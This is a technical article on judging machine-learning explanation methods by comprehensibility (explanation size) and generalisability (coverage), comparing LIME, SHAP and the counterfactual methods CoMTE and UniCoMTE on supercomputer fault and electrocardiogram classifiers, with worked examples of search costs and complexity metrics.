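# Evaluating explanation methods by comprehensibility and generalisability

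## The two measures and the explanations they judge

Comprehensibility and generalisability are two criteria for judging explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand an explanation, and researchers usually measure it by counting the variables the explanation names. Generalisability is whether an explanation of one decision also holds for similar ones. Researchers measure it by making the change the explanation identifies in other cases and counting how often the model's decision changes there too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar et al., 2020) sets out both criteria, along with two others, for models that read many streams of measurements at once. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan et al., 2025) applies both criteria to a model that diagnoses heart conditions from electrocardiograms.

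### Classifiers and flips

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It learns from a training set, a collection of examples labelled with their correct classes. One of the classifiers that Ates and colleagues studied monitors a supercomputer. Software on each computer in the machine records hundreds of quantities over time, such as processor use, network traffic and the rate at which programs claim memory. Each recording is a time series and counts as one variable. The classifier uses a 45-second window of 839 variables to classify the computer as healthy or as having one of several faults. One fault is a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it. Ates and colleagues produced the leaks on purpose by running a program that imitates the fault alongside scientific benchmark software.

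The classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a window gets 0.80 for "memory leak" and 0.15 for "healthy". An edit to the input that lowers the probability of "memory leak" to 0.60 weakens the prediction but doesn't change the label. An edit that makes "healthy" the most probable class does change the label, which is called a flip.

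The reasons for a label are hard to read off the classifier itself. It computes 11 statistics from each time series (the mean, the maximum, several percentiles and so on), which gives more than 9,000 features, and passes them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. The forest had 100 trees and over 50,000 nodes, the points at which a tree branches or ends. A global explanation is meant to describe the whole classifier, while a local explanation accounts for a single prediction. Ates and colleagues devised their two measures for local explanations.

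### Explanations that return scores

A feature attribution explains a prediction by scoring the influence of each input feature. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, as the most widely adopted techniques for explaining black-box models, whose inner workings the user does not inspect.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Around one input, LIME replaces the classifier with a simpler model that a person can read. It makes many altered copies of the input, obtains the classifier's probability for each, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Then it fits a linear model to those probabilities, and the weights of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

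$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ near the input $x$, $\pi_x$ sets what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For linear models Ribeiro and colleagues suggest counting the non-zero weights, and for text they cap the number of words at a limit $K$. A count of features was thus already standing in for readability in 2016. Their own illustration is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu: sneezing and headache get weights in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue gets a weight against it. They also warn that a feature can matter near one input and not across the whole model, or the other way round.

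Ates and colleagues ran LIME on a window that the forest had correctly labelled "memory leak". LIME returned ten features, the software's default number. One was a 95th percentile of page allocations above 83, which counted towards the label (a page is a fixed-size block of memory). Other features counted against the label, but the output did not show which other label they counted towards.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The calculation starts from a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known, and reveals the features one at a time, recording how far each moves the prediction. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over all orders. The score of feature $i$ is

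$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In an invented example, the base probability of "memory leak" is 0.10. Feature A alone raises it to 0.50, feature B alone raises it to 0.30, and both together raise it to 0.80. If A comes first, A adds 0.40 and B adds 0.30. If B comes first, B adds 0.20 and A adds 0.50. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP scores of 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B. Together with the base value, they add up to the actual prediction of 0.80, as SHAP scores always do.

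For the memory-leak window, SHAP returned 187 features with very similar scores. One was the 75th percentile of page allocations, with a value of 5,127. A reader who does not know the normal value cannot tell whether that is high or low.

Neither list shows which changes to the input would change the label. Li and colleagues make this complaint about both methods, since the scores rank parts of the input against one another but don't show how much a given change would affect the decision.

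### Explanations that return an edited input

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that the model classifies differently, and the difference between the two versions serves as the reason for the original prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 a year, and who would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. One or more variables change while the rest stay constant. Ideally the values change as little as possible, which Wachter and colleagues, borrowing from philosophy, call the closest possible world. The person who receives the explanation doesn't need to know the model's internal logic and may be able to act on the explanation or contest the decision.

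Wachter and colleagues compute the new values. Ates and colleagues thought this unsafe for supercomputer data because physical limits constrain the measurements, so a computed series may describe a run that could never happen. LIME and SHAP have a related weakness, since both vary features as if they were independent and can test the classifier on a series whose 75th percentile lies below its 50th. Ates and colleagues' method, CoMTE, takes its values from a distractor, which is a real training example of the target class, the class that the edited input should receive. CoMTE copies whole variables from the distractor into the input being explained and searches for a small set that changes the prediction to the target class.

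For the memory-leak window, the target class was "healthy", and two variables were enough. The first was the number of page allocations per second. CoMTE plots the original series next to the distractor's, so the reader can see that the leaking run allocates memory repeatedly at regular intervals. The second variable counts successful allocations of "huge pages", which are unusually large blocks of memory. Its inclusion is odd, because a leak need not involve huge pages, and such allocations may fail when memory is fragmented. Ates and colleagues inferred that their training runs were biased towards unfragmented memory, probably because all the runs were short.

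So the explanation was informative about this classifier but a poor guide to memory leaks in general. The definition allows for this because, as Wachter and colleagues put it, a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, and the belief need not reflect reality.

### Why explanations are hard to grade

LIME, SHAP and CoMTE gave three different explanations of one prediction. Ates and colleagues compare this to the film *Rashomon*, whose characters tell vastly different versions of the same incident. Researchers seldom know the classifier's true reasoning, so they can seldom use the natural test of comparing each explanation with it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) say there is no reference answer because producing one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the same obstacle for language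 models that explain their own answers.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not solve the problem. If an explanation of the memory leak named the speed of a cooling fan, an engineer would find it strange but could not tell whether the explanation method had failed or the classifier really relied on fan speed. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this ambiguity as a reason to separate tests of what people understand from automatic tests of technical correctness.

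Researchers therefore work with stand-ins, computable quantities that should track the property they care about. Different stand-ins rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, and may capture different aspects of the same property. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed that any two of three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Ates and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had no consensus on measures. Dembinsky and colleagues later reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups, which suggests how far the field has spread since.

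### Size and coverage

Ates and colleagues settled on four criteria for explanations and restated them in the published version of their work, *Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (2021). Faithfulness means that an explanation reflects the classifier's actual reasoning. Comprehensibility means that a person can understand it without special knowledge of machine learning. Robustness means that similar cases receive similar explanations. Generalisability means that what a person learns from one explanation applies to the classifier's other predictions.

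The proxy for comprehensibility is size, the number of variables that an explanation names or changes. Lower is better, and the CoMTE explanation of the memory leak has a size of two. The main argument for counting variables comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of social science research, which found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and pick out one or two causes instead. Ates and colleagues add that each variable on a supercomputer is a separate counter or gauge, and understanding it typically takes expertise. Wachter and colleagues had already favoured counterfactuals that change few variables, as easier to communicate and comprehend. These are reasons to expect that small explanations help, but they are not a test on readers, and two obscure counters may be harder to follow than four familiar ones.

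Coverage is the proxy for generalisability. The researcher makes an explanation from one case, called the source case, then makes the same edits, with the same variables from the same distractor, in other cases of the same condition. Cases belong to the same condition if they share both their true class and their predicted class. Coverage is the share of those other cases whose prediction flips. Suppose a classifier has mistaken 13 healthy windows for memory leaks, and the explanation of one of them replaces two variables. If the same replacement flips nine of the other 12, coverage is 75%. An engineer could then learn about a whole type of mistake from one explanation instead of inspecting each mistake.

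Validity, the share of explanations that flip their own source case, is a different measure. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) lists it among the usual measures for counterfactuals. Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean whether a method can supply an explanation for everything that needs one.

Comprehensibility is easy to confuse with comprehensiveness, which measures something else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness for models that classify text and point to the words behind their decision. It is the drop in the predicted class's probability after someone deletes those words:

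$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model $m$ gives to the predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.50. A large drop suggests that the words influenced the prediction, so the measure is relevant to faithfulness. It does not measure how easy the explanation is to read. An explanation that listed nearly every word of a long document could score very well on comprehensiveness but be nearly useless to a person.

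### From loan decisions to heart recordings

Schlegel and Seidl credit Wachter and colleagues with popularising the idea of explaining a classifier by changing its input. Wachter and colleagues name David Martens and Foster Provost as their closest predecessors in machine learning, for a method that finds words whose removal stops a classifier from labelling a website "adult". Wachter and colleagues focused on the person affected by a decision, so they considered a counterfactual good if it served that person.

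With CoMTE, Ates and colleagues applied the idea to inputs with hundreds of time series, which they believed nobody had done before. They call the variables "metrics" in their 2020 preprint. CoMTE's users are engineers who look after a system and want to know why it repeatedly goes wrong. Coverage matters to them because an explanation that fits only one problem is of little help.

UniCoMTE keeps CoMTE's substitution method and makes it work with the main machine learning libraries. Li and colleagues applied it to 12-lead recordings, in which each lead is a separate trace of the heart's electrical activity. They counted segments of a lead, whereas Ates and colleagues had counted whole time series. They defined generalisability as the ability of an explanation for one misclassified recording to correct others of the same type. Of the four original criteria, they measured only comprehensibility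 and generalisability, but they also asked seven cardiology clinicians to rate the explanations.

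## Finding the fewest variables that flip a prediction

The size of a counterfactual explanation depends on both the classifier and how well the search finds a small set of variables. If changing two variables would flip the prediction but the search returns five, the explanation looks less comprehensible than it could have been. CoMTE treats the search as an optimisation problem. It gives each candidate set of variables a single number, the loss, and looks for a set with a low loss.

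### The edited input and its loss

Ates and colleagues write the source case as a table, $x_{test}$, with a row for each of its $m$ variables and a column for each moment in time. The distractor, $x_{dist}$, is a table of the same shape. The edited input is

$$x' = (I_m - A)\,x_{test} + A\,x_{dist}$$

where $I_m$ is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $A$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal contains only zeros and ones. A one in position $j$ copies the whole of row $j$ from the distractor, and a zero keeps the original row. With three variables and the diagonal 0, 1, 0, the edited input has the distractor's second series and the original first and third. CoMTE cannot copy half a series or move a series part of the way towards the distractor's. The size of the explanation is the number of ones, written $\|A\|_1$.

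The edited input should have a high probability of belonging to the target class $c$, and it should contain few substitutions. The loss combines the two aims:

$$L = (1 - f_c(x'))^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

Here $f_c(x')$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each substitution. In an invented example with $\lambda = 0.01$, two substitutions that bring the probability to 0.90 have a loss of 0.0300, and three that bring it to 0.99 have a loss of 0.0301, so the smaller explanation is slightly preferred.

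In practice Ates and colleagues minimise a relaxed version. Pushing the probability all the way to 1 was usually not feasible, and the extra effort didn't change the explanations much. The relaxed loss is

$$L = \bigl((\tau - f_c(x'))^+\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,(\|A\|_1 - \delta)^+$$

where the plus sign turns any negative number into zero. The target probability $\tau$ is 0.95, and raising the probability beyond it no longer lowers the loss. The allowance $\delta$ is 3, so the first three substitutions are free. Ates and colleagues chose 0.95 by experiment. For the allowance they cite Miller's survey, although elsewhere they cite the same survey for the finding that people prefer one or two causes.

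The relaxation reverses the result of the invented example. Two substitutions that give the target class a probability of 0.90 now have a loss of 0.0025, and three that give it 0.99 have a loss of zero. Two variables are enough to flip the prediction, since no other class can have a probability above 0.10, but the loss is lower with a third because it raises the target class's probability. A CoMTE explanation can therefore include more variables than are needed to flip the prediction, and the 0.95 target may also affect coverage.

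The loss doesn't guarantee a flip either, and how far short it can fall depends on $\lambda$. tscf_eval, a Python package with its own implementation of CoMTE, sets $\lambda$ to 0.8 by default. A four-variable explanation that raises the target class's probability to 0.95 then has a loss of 0.8. A three-variable explanation that leaves that probability at 0.10 has a loss of about 0.72, so it ranks as better even though it almost certainly fails to change the label. Anyone who reports explanation sizes from such a search should also report validity.

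### How CoMTE searches

CoMTE first chooses distractors, which are the correctly classified training examples of the target class that are nearest to the source case. It stores the correctly classified examples of each class in a separate KD-tree. The tree divides examples into regions by their values, so a search for near neighbours can skip most of them. The user decides how many distractors to try, depending on how long they are willing to wait, and can remove examples from a very large training set beforehand.

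Near distractors should give small explanations. The supercomputer data came from eight applications that use memory and the network differently. A healthy run of the same application as the leaking run is likely to differ from it mainly because of the leak, while a healthy run of another application differs in many unrelated ways. CoMTE measures nearness by Euclidean distance, which compares two series moment by moment, so two runs with the same regular peaks can be far apart if the peaks fall at different times. By default, tscf_eval uses dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for such shifts and that Ates and colleagues mention as an option.

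Each explanation uses only one distractor. This makes the search smaller and lets an engineer look up the logs of the run that supplied the new values. It also means that some substitution always flips the label, because substituting every variable turns the source case into the distractor, which already has the target class. If the classifier gives the distractor a probability of only 0.70, however, full substitution flips the label but misses the 0.95 target, so the pseudocode in Ates and colleagues' preprint requires a distractor that reaches the target on its own.

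For each distractor, CoMTE can choose the variables by greedy search. It tries substituting each variable on its own, keeps the substitution that raises the target probability most, and then tries each remaining variable on top of it. It repeats this until the probability reaches 0.95. With 839 variables, a two-variable explanation takes 839 trials in the first round and 838 in the second, or 1,677 calls to the classifier. A ten-variable explanation takes 8,345 calls.

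Greedy search works badly when variables matter only in combination. If replacing either of two series alone leaves the probability unchanged, the first round of trials can't show that replacing both would work. The procedure that Ates and colleagues describe keeps adding variables until it reaches the target, so it eventually succeeds but may include useless variables. The tscf_eval code stops when no substitution helps and can return the input unchanged. Both programs are called CoMTE, but their explanations can differ in size and validity on the same data.

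Because greedy search is slow with many variables, Ates and colleagues also use random-restart hill climbing. It starts from a random set of substitutions, then randomly adds or removes one variable. The search keeps the change if the relaxed loss does not rise, and otherwise tries another. It restarts from a new random set after too many failed changes in a row or when it reaches a step limit. The restarts help because hill climbing easily gets stuck at a set that no single change improves, even when a very different set would be better.

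Hill climbing can keep irrelevant variables from its random starting set, so CoMTE prunes any variable that has no effect on the target probability. In rare cases this removes every variable, and CoMTE falls back on greedy search. Finally, it compares the sets found for the different distractors and returns the one with the lowest loss.

Hill climbing is faster, but greedy search gave more similar explanations for similar cases on a data set of hand signals, which has 24 series for the positions of people's hands, wrists, thumbs and elbows. Ates and colleagues attribute this to greedy search inspecting every variable before it chooses, while hill climbing may stop at an acceptable set when a better one exists.

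### What UniCoMTE changes

UniCoMTE keeps this procedure, including the KD-trees, the hill climbing and the greedy fallback. Li and colleagues added two layers of software around it. A model wrapper lets the search request probabilities in the same way whichever library the classifier was written in, and can apply extra steps such as the heart model's separate decision thresholds for its six diagnoses. A data wrapper arranges the recordings in a table indexed by lead and time.

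The second wrapper directly affects the size of an explanation because it lets UniCoMTE substitute segments, each covering one lead over one stretch of time. An explanation can then cover part of a trace instead of all ten seconds, and there are many more candidates to search. Li and colleagues say hill climbing is still slow enough to limit large-scale or real-time use.

Some of the supposedly normal recordings in the pool of distractors were flat or distorted, probably because of faulty sensors. Copying a flat trace into an abnormal recording might well flip the prediction, but a cardiologist would learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues removed 821 nearly flat recordings from the training data, but some poor traces remained.

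### Why the smallest set is hard to find

CoMTE uses approximate searches because finding the smallest set of variables that flips a prediction is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ates and colleagues proved the problem is NP-hard by reduction, showing that a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

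They chose the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of every set in a collection. Suppose several committees each need a member who can take minutes, and a manager wants to train as few people as possible. The people trained are a hitting set because every committee includes at least one of them.

The proof turns any such problem into a classifier. Each element becomes a variable with a value of 0 or 1, which is treated as a time series with a single reading. Each set becomes a decision tree that votes for the target class if any variable in the set is 1. Every variable in the source case is 0, so no tree votes for the target class. Every variable in the distractor is 1, so substituting a variable changes it from 0 to 1 and makes every tree whose set contains it vote for the target class. The forest's probability for the target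 class is the share of trees that vote for it, which reaches 1 only when the substituted variables include at least one from every set. The smallest set of substitutions that brings the probability to 1 is therefore the smallest hitting set.

The difficulty in Ates and colleagues' final theorem comes from keeping the set of substituted variables small, although they word the theorem as a claim about maximising the target probability. In the forest they construct, substituting every variable brings the probability to 1. The proof describes the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular forest trained on real data.

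Greedy search can miss the smallest set of variables even in a forest of six trees. Suppose each tree votes for the target class if any variable in its set is substituted, and the sets are {a, c}, {a, c}, {a}, {b, c}, {b, c} and {b}. Substituting *a* alone wins three votes, *b* three and *c* four, so greedy search takes *c* first. Then *a* and *b* would each add one vote. Greedy search takes *a*, but still needs *b* for the last tree, so it selects all three variables. Substituting only *a* and *b* would have won all six votes.

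| Variables substituted | Votes for the target class | Probability | Relaxed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.080 |
| c, a | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| c, a, b | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| a, b | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0 |

Removing *c* at the end recovers the smaller set, because *a* and *b* already hit every tree that *c* hits. The relaxed loss does not favour removing *c*, since it penalises neither two substitutions nor three. The pruning step would remove *c*, but Ates and colleagues describe pruning as a check on hill climbing, and a greedy explanation without pruning would keep *c*.

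The table also shows that the smallest explanation depends on the 0.95 target. With two classes, four votes out of six are enough to change the label, so *c* alone is the smallest explanation of a flip. The pair *a* and *b* is the smallest only if the probability has to reach 0.95, which requires all six trees to agree.

### Sets that cannot shrink and sets that are smallest

Pruning worked in this example because the smallest set lay inside the one that greedy search had found, which is not always the case. In a forest of two trees with the sets {a, b} and {a, c}, the variables *b* and *c* together win both votes. Pruning can't remove either, because each wins a vote that the other doesn't. But *a* wins both votes alone, and pruning can't reach {a} from {b, c} because it only removes variables.

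Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, distinguish subset-minimal from cardinality-minimal explanations. A subset-minimal explanation, such as {b, c}, contains no smaller explanation. A cardinality-minimal explanation, such as {a}, has the fewest variables of any explanation. Writers on counterfactuals often call both kinds "minimal", so a reader may assume that no explanation with fewer variables exists.

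CoMTE's pruning doesn't guarantee even subset-minimality. It removes only variables that have no effect on the target probability, so it keeps a variable that raises the probability from 0.96 to 0.98, although the explanation would meet the target without it. Testing variables one at a time can also miss a pair that could be removed together. For example, a classifier might change its prediction when two linked counters disagree, so restoring only one to its original value would undo the flip, even though restoring both would preserve it.

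The difficulty of finding the true minimum depends on the classifier. For a single decision tree, Ordyniak and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method that finds the smallest set of features whose change would alter the prediction. For majority-vote ensembles of trees, they prove that finding even a subset-minimal set is NP-hard in general, including when each tree is small. They relate many of their hardness results to the problem of deciding whether a model gives the same answer for every input. CoMTE avoids that problem because its distractor is a real case for which the classifier gives a different answer.

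Exhaustive search can be practical when the smallest set is small. It tries each variable alone, then every pair, and so on until a set flips the prediction. Ordyniak and colleagues give this method for features with two possible values. It also works for CoMTE once the distractor is fixed, since each variable is then either substituted or not. With 839 variables there are 351,541 pairs, which a fast classifier can evaluate, but there are about 98 million sets of three and more than $10^{22}$ sets of ten.

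A greedy explanation of one or two variables is the smallest possible for its distractor and the 0.95 target. Greedy search first tries every variable alone and stops if one reaches the target, so it goes on to find a pair only when no single variable from that distractor is enough. Another training example might still have provided a single variable that worked. Greedy search does not guarantee the smallest explanation at sizes of three or more, as the forest of six trees shows, and hill climbing does not guarantee it at any size above one. Ates and colleagues cite a logarithmic limit on how far greedy search can overshoot in the hitting set problem, but they acknowledge that they provide no bound for CoMTE itself.

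Researchers can do better when they can read the classifier's internals. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, use the fact that a decision tree only compares features with fixed thresholds. All values between two neighbouring thresholds send a case down the same branches, so their solver only has to choose an interval for each feature, not an exact value. It tracks the leaf the case would reach in each tree, adds up the scores of those leaves, and rules out combinations until it has proved that no smaller edit gives the target class. The size of an edit can be the number of changed features, though most of their experiments used the total amount of change.

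They tested the solver on ten data sets with ensembles of 100 trees. For random forests whose trees contribute probabilities instead of single votes, the median time to a proven optimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the data sets. Exact answers are therefore possible for forests of a useful size, even though the problem is NP-hard. But these forests had at most 59 input features and, at a depth of five, no more than 6,300 nodes, while the supercomputer forest had more than 9,000 features and 50,000 nodes. Unlike CoMTE, the solver computes new values, which can be implausible. Without an extra constraint, as few as 18% of the optimal edits on one data set passed a separate outlier detector. With the constraint, all of them passed, but the median times rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

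Khouna and colleagues also report that approximate methods for tree ensembles have produced explanations that change the input more than ten times as much as necessary. Those results don't concern CoMTE, and ten times as much change need not mean ten times as many variables, but they are a reason not to assume that a heuristic has found the minimum. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes exact methods as particularly successful for tree ensembles, whose structure suits them. For neural networks, *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025) presents an approximate method called CONFETTI. It substitutes values from the nearest example of another class, and chooses where to do so using the network's class activation maps, which indicate the stretches of the input that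 most influenced the prediction.

### The sizes that CoMTE and UniCoMTE found

The memory-leak explanation used two of the 839 series, which was a typical number. Ates and colleagues report that most of CoMTE's explanations contained fewer than three series and that difficult cases needed up to ten. The allowance in the loss cannot explain why so many contained only one or two, because it permits a third variable without a penalty. The more likely reasons are that greedy search stops as soon as it reaches the target and that pruning removes unneeded variables from the results of hill climbing.

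One of the larger explanations was for a different classifier, an autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct healthy recordings. It flags any recording it reconstructs poorly as anomalous. It had labelled a run with a network fault as healthy, and CoMTE had to replace six network counters to change the label. Some counted packets and others counted flits, the small units that make up a packet. According to Ates and colleagues, changing the packet counts without the flit counts did not change the prediction, so the autoencoder had learned that these counters rise and fall together.

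The smallest explanation available in such a case may have six variables. It may be easier to read than its size suggests, because four of the six plots looked the same as the other two and all six showed the same thing, that the classifier would have recognised the fault if there had been more network traffic. The size measure counts each variable separately, however closely related they are.

Li and colleagues applied UniCoMTE to all 149 test recordings that the heart model had classified as abnormal, with "normal" as the target class. The explanations replaced 2.93 segments on average, and most replaced two. If "most" means more than half, the rest must have averaged almost four or more. These figures look similar to CoMTE's, but the methods use different units. UniCoMTE replaces segments of a lead, CoMTE replaces whole series, which are larger, and SHAP and LIME list individual features.

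Li and colleagues describe the segments as the minimal set needed to change the prediction. Hill climbing cannot establish that a set is minimal, so 2.93 is better read as the average size of the explanations the search found. An exhaustive search with the same distractors and target would have given an average of 2.93 or less.

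## Comparing sizes when methods count different things

The size of a counterfactual explanation is the number of variables it changes. The size of an attribution is harder to define, because SHAP gives nearly every feature a score, however small, and LIME returns as many features as the user requests. Ates and colleagues criticise LIME for offering no guidance on choosing that number, but they still used size to argue that their counterfactuals are easier to understand than SHAP or LIME attributions. Li and colleagues made the same argument for heart recordings. Checking these comparisons requires knowing which scores count towards an attribution's size and what each method treats as a single feature.

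### Turning scores into a size

Most size measures ignore whether a score counts for or against the prediction. Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, divide the absolute value of each score by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_j|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $d$ is the number of features, and $p_i$ is the feature's share. One can count the features whose share exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, or keep only the top $k$. The threshold gives a whole number that looks like a counterfactual's size, but someone has to pick $\epsilon$. Picking $k$ fixes the size in advance, so the size can no longer show which of two attributions is simpler.

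Bhatt and colleagues avoid both choices by taking the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one feature has the whole share, and reaches its maximum of $\ln d$ when all features have equal shares. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation. The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally important features that would produce the same entropy.

The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, works in the other direction. With the shares in ascending order, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(d)}$, it is

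$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{2i - d - 1}{d}\, p_{(i)}$$

Equal shares give zero, and a single feature with the whole share gives $(d-1)/d$, so higher is simpler.

These measures can disagree about which of two attributions is simpler. Suppose two methods explain the same prediction using ten features. Attribution A gives four features shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the other six nothing. Attribution B gives one feature 0.73 and each of the other nine 0.03.

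| Measure | A | B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a share above 0.05 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Features with a share above 0.01 | 4 | 10 | A |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.18 | B |
| Gini index | 0.70 | 0.63 | A |
| Entropy of the top four | 1.28 | 0.47 | B |
| Gini index of the top four | 0.25 | 0.64 | B |

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 reverses the result, because B's nine small shares then count. B scores better on entropy because it has one dominant feature, but the margin is small, with $e^H$ at 3.6 for A and 3.2 for B. A scores better on the Gini index because six of its shares are zero.

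The last two rows keep only the four highest shares and rescale them to add up to one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly gives every method's list the same length for a given text before computing entropy. This makes the methods comparable but removes the long tail that made B look complicated. B now scores much better on the Gini index.

Nguyen and Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, bring the classifier itself into the measurement. Their effective complexity is the smallest number of top-scored features that keeps the prediction roughly where it was:

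$$\min\{k : \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), f(x'))] < \epsilon\}$$

The altered input $x'$ keeps the $k$ highest-scored features of $x$ and lets the others vary. $\ell$ measures how much the predictions for $x$ and $x'$ differ, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. A low value means a reader can ignore the remaining features, including some that have a small effect.

Effective complexity depends on the classifier as well as the scores in the table. If the classifier relies on only one feature, and both attributions rank it first, both have an effective complexity of 1. If A ranks that feature third, its effective complexity is 3, even though its shares haven't changed. The measure therefore penalises a wrong order as well as a long list, so a high value might mean that the explanation is unfaithful rather than hard to read. Entropy is easy to compute, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that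 it may not match how people think about complexity.

Papers use the name "effective complexity" for different calculations. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the number of scores above a threshold. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, uses it for a version of Nguyen and Martínez's measure and calls its own threshold measure "Sundararajan complexity".

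### A setting that changes the size

The user of LIME sets its length openly. Other attribution methods have settings that do much the same thing less visibly. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, move step by step from a black image to the real one and, at each step, divide the change in the model's output among the features. Feature $i$ gets the weight

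$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is how steeply the output changes with that feature and $\tau$ is a temperature that the user chooses. Take two features whose squared slopes are 4 and 1. At a temperature of 3 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.3 the first feature gets more than 0.99, and at 30 the two are nearly level, at 0.52 and 0.48.

Myana and colleagues, who reasonably wanted stable and well-localised maps, tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3 because it worked well for several models. But changing the temperature alone can make the attribution for the same classifier and image "simple" or "complex", so anyone who compares entropies should report the temperature used.

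### What the benchmarks rank as simple

LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, compares 17 explanation methods on images and three-dimensional data. Its three complexity measures are entropy, the Gini index and the threshold count. On images, layer-wise relevance propagation gave the simplest maps by all three measures. This method passes the prediction backwards through a neural network, dividing it among the inputs layer by layer. Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP that averages over many starting images, ranked last on all three.

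| Method | Average complexity rank on images (1 = simplest of 17) |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.0 |
| LIME | 6.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 17.0 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, ranked as fairly complex. Klein and colleagues did not trust this result, because its maps looked to them more localised and less noisy than many others. They think this happened because every measure treats each pixel as a separate feature. A patch of a thousand neighbouring pixels counts as a thousand things to understand, even if a person sees one dog's head, so a method that highlights a few scattered pixels scores better. Because all three measures share this flaw, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Klein and colleagues recommend new measures or studies with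 people.

The ranks also depend on the data. Expected Gradients came last on images but had an average rank of 7.0 out of 17 on three-dimensional medical scans.

The same difficulty affects a later benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers and measured complexity with a Gini-style coefficient. The methods score images at different resolutions. LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels, while gradient methods score every pixel. On several of the classifiers, Grad-CAM computes a 7-by-7 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value covers about a thousand pixels. A difference in the coefficient may therefore reflect the size of the blocks as much as the simplicity of the explanation.

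A more concentrated map is not always better, either. In satellite images, a class such as forest can fill most of the frame, so an accurate map should spread its scores widely. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a case in which a compact but misleading map scored better on the Gini index because the index treats a smaller area as a simpler explanation.

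### SHAP and LIME against CoMTE

The unit matters just as much in the comparison that introduced size as a measure for time series. For the memory leak, Ates and colleagues compared SHAP's 187 features with CoMTE's two series. These numbers count different things, so their ratio of more than 90 to one doesn't compare the sizes of the explanations. SHAP scored the random forest's inputs, which are 11 statistics per series, so its 187 features could come from as few as 17 series. CoMTE's two series supply 22 features.

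| Unit | SHAP | CoMTE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 187 | 22 |
| Whole series | 17 to 187 | 2 |

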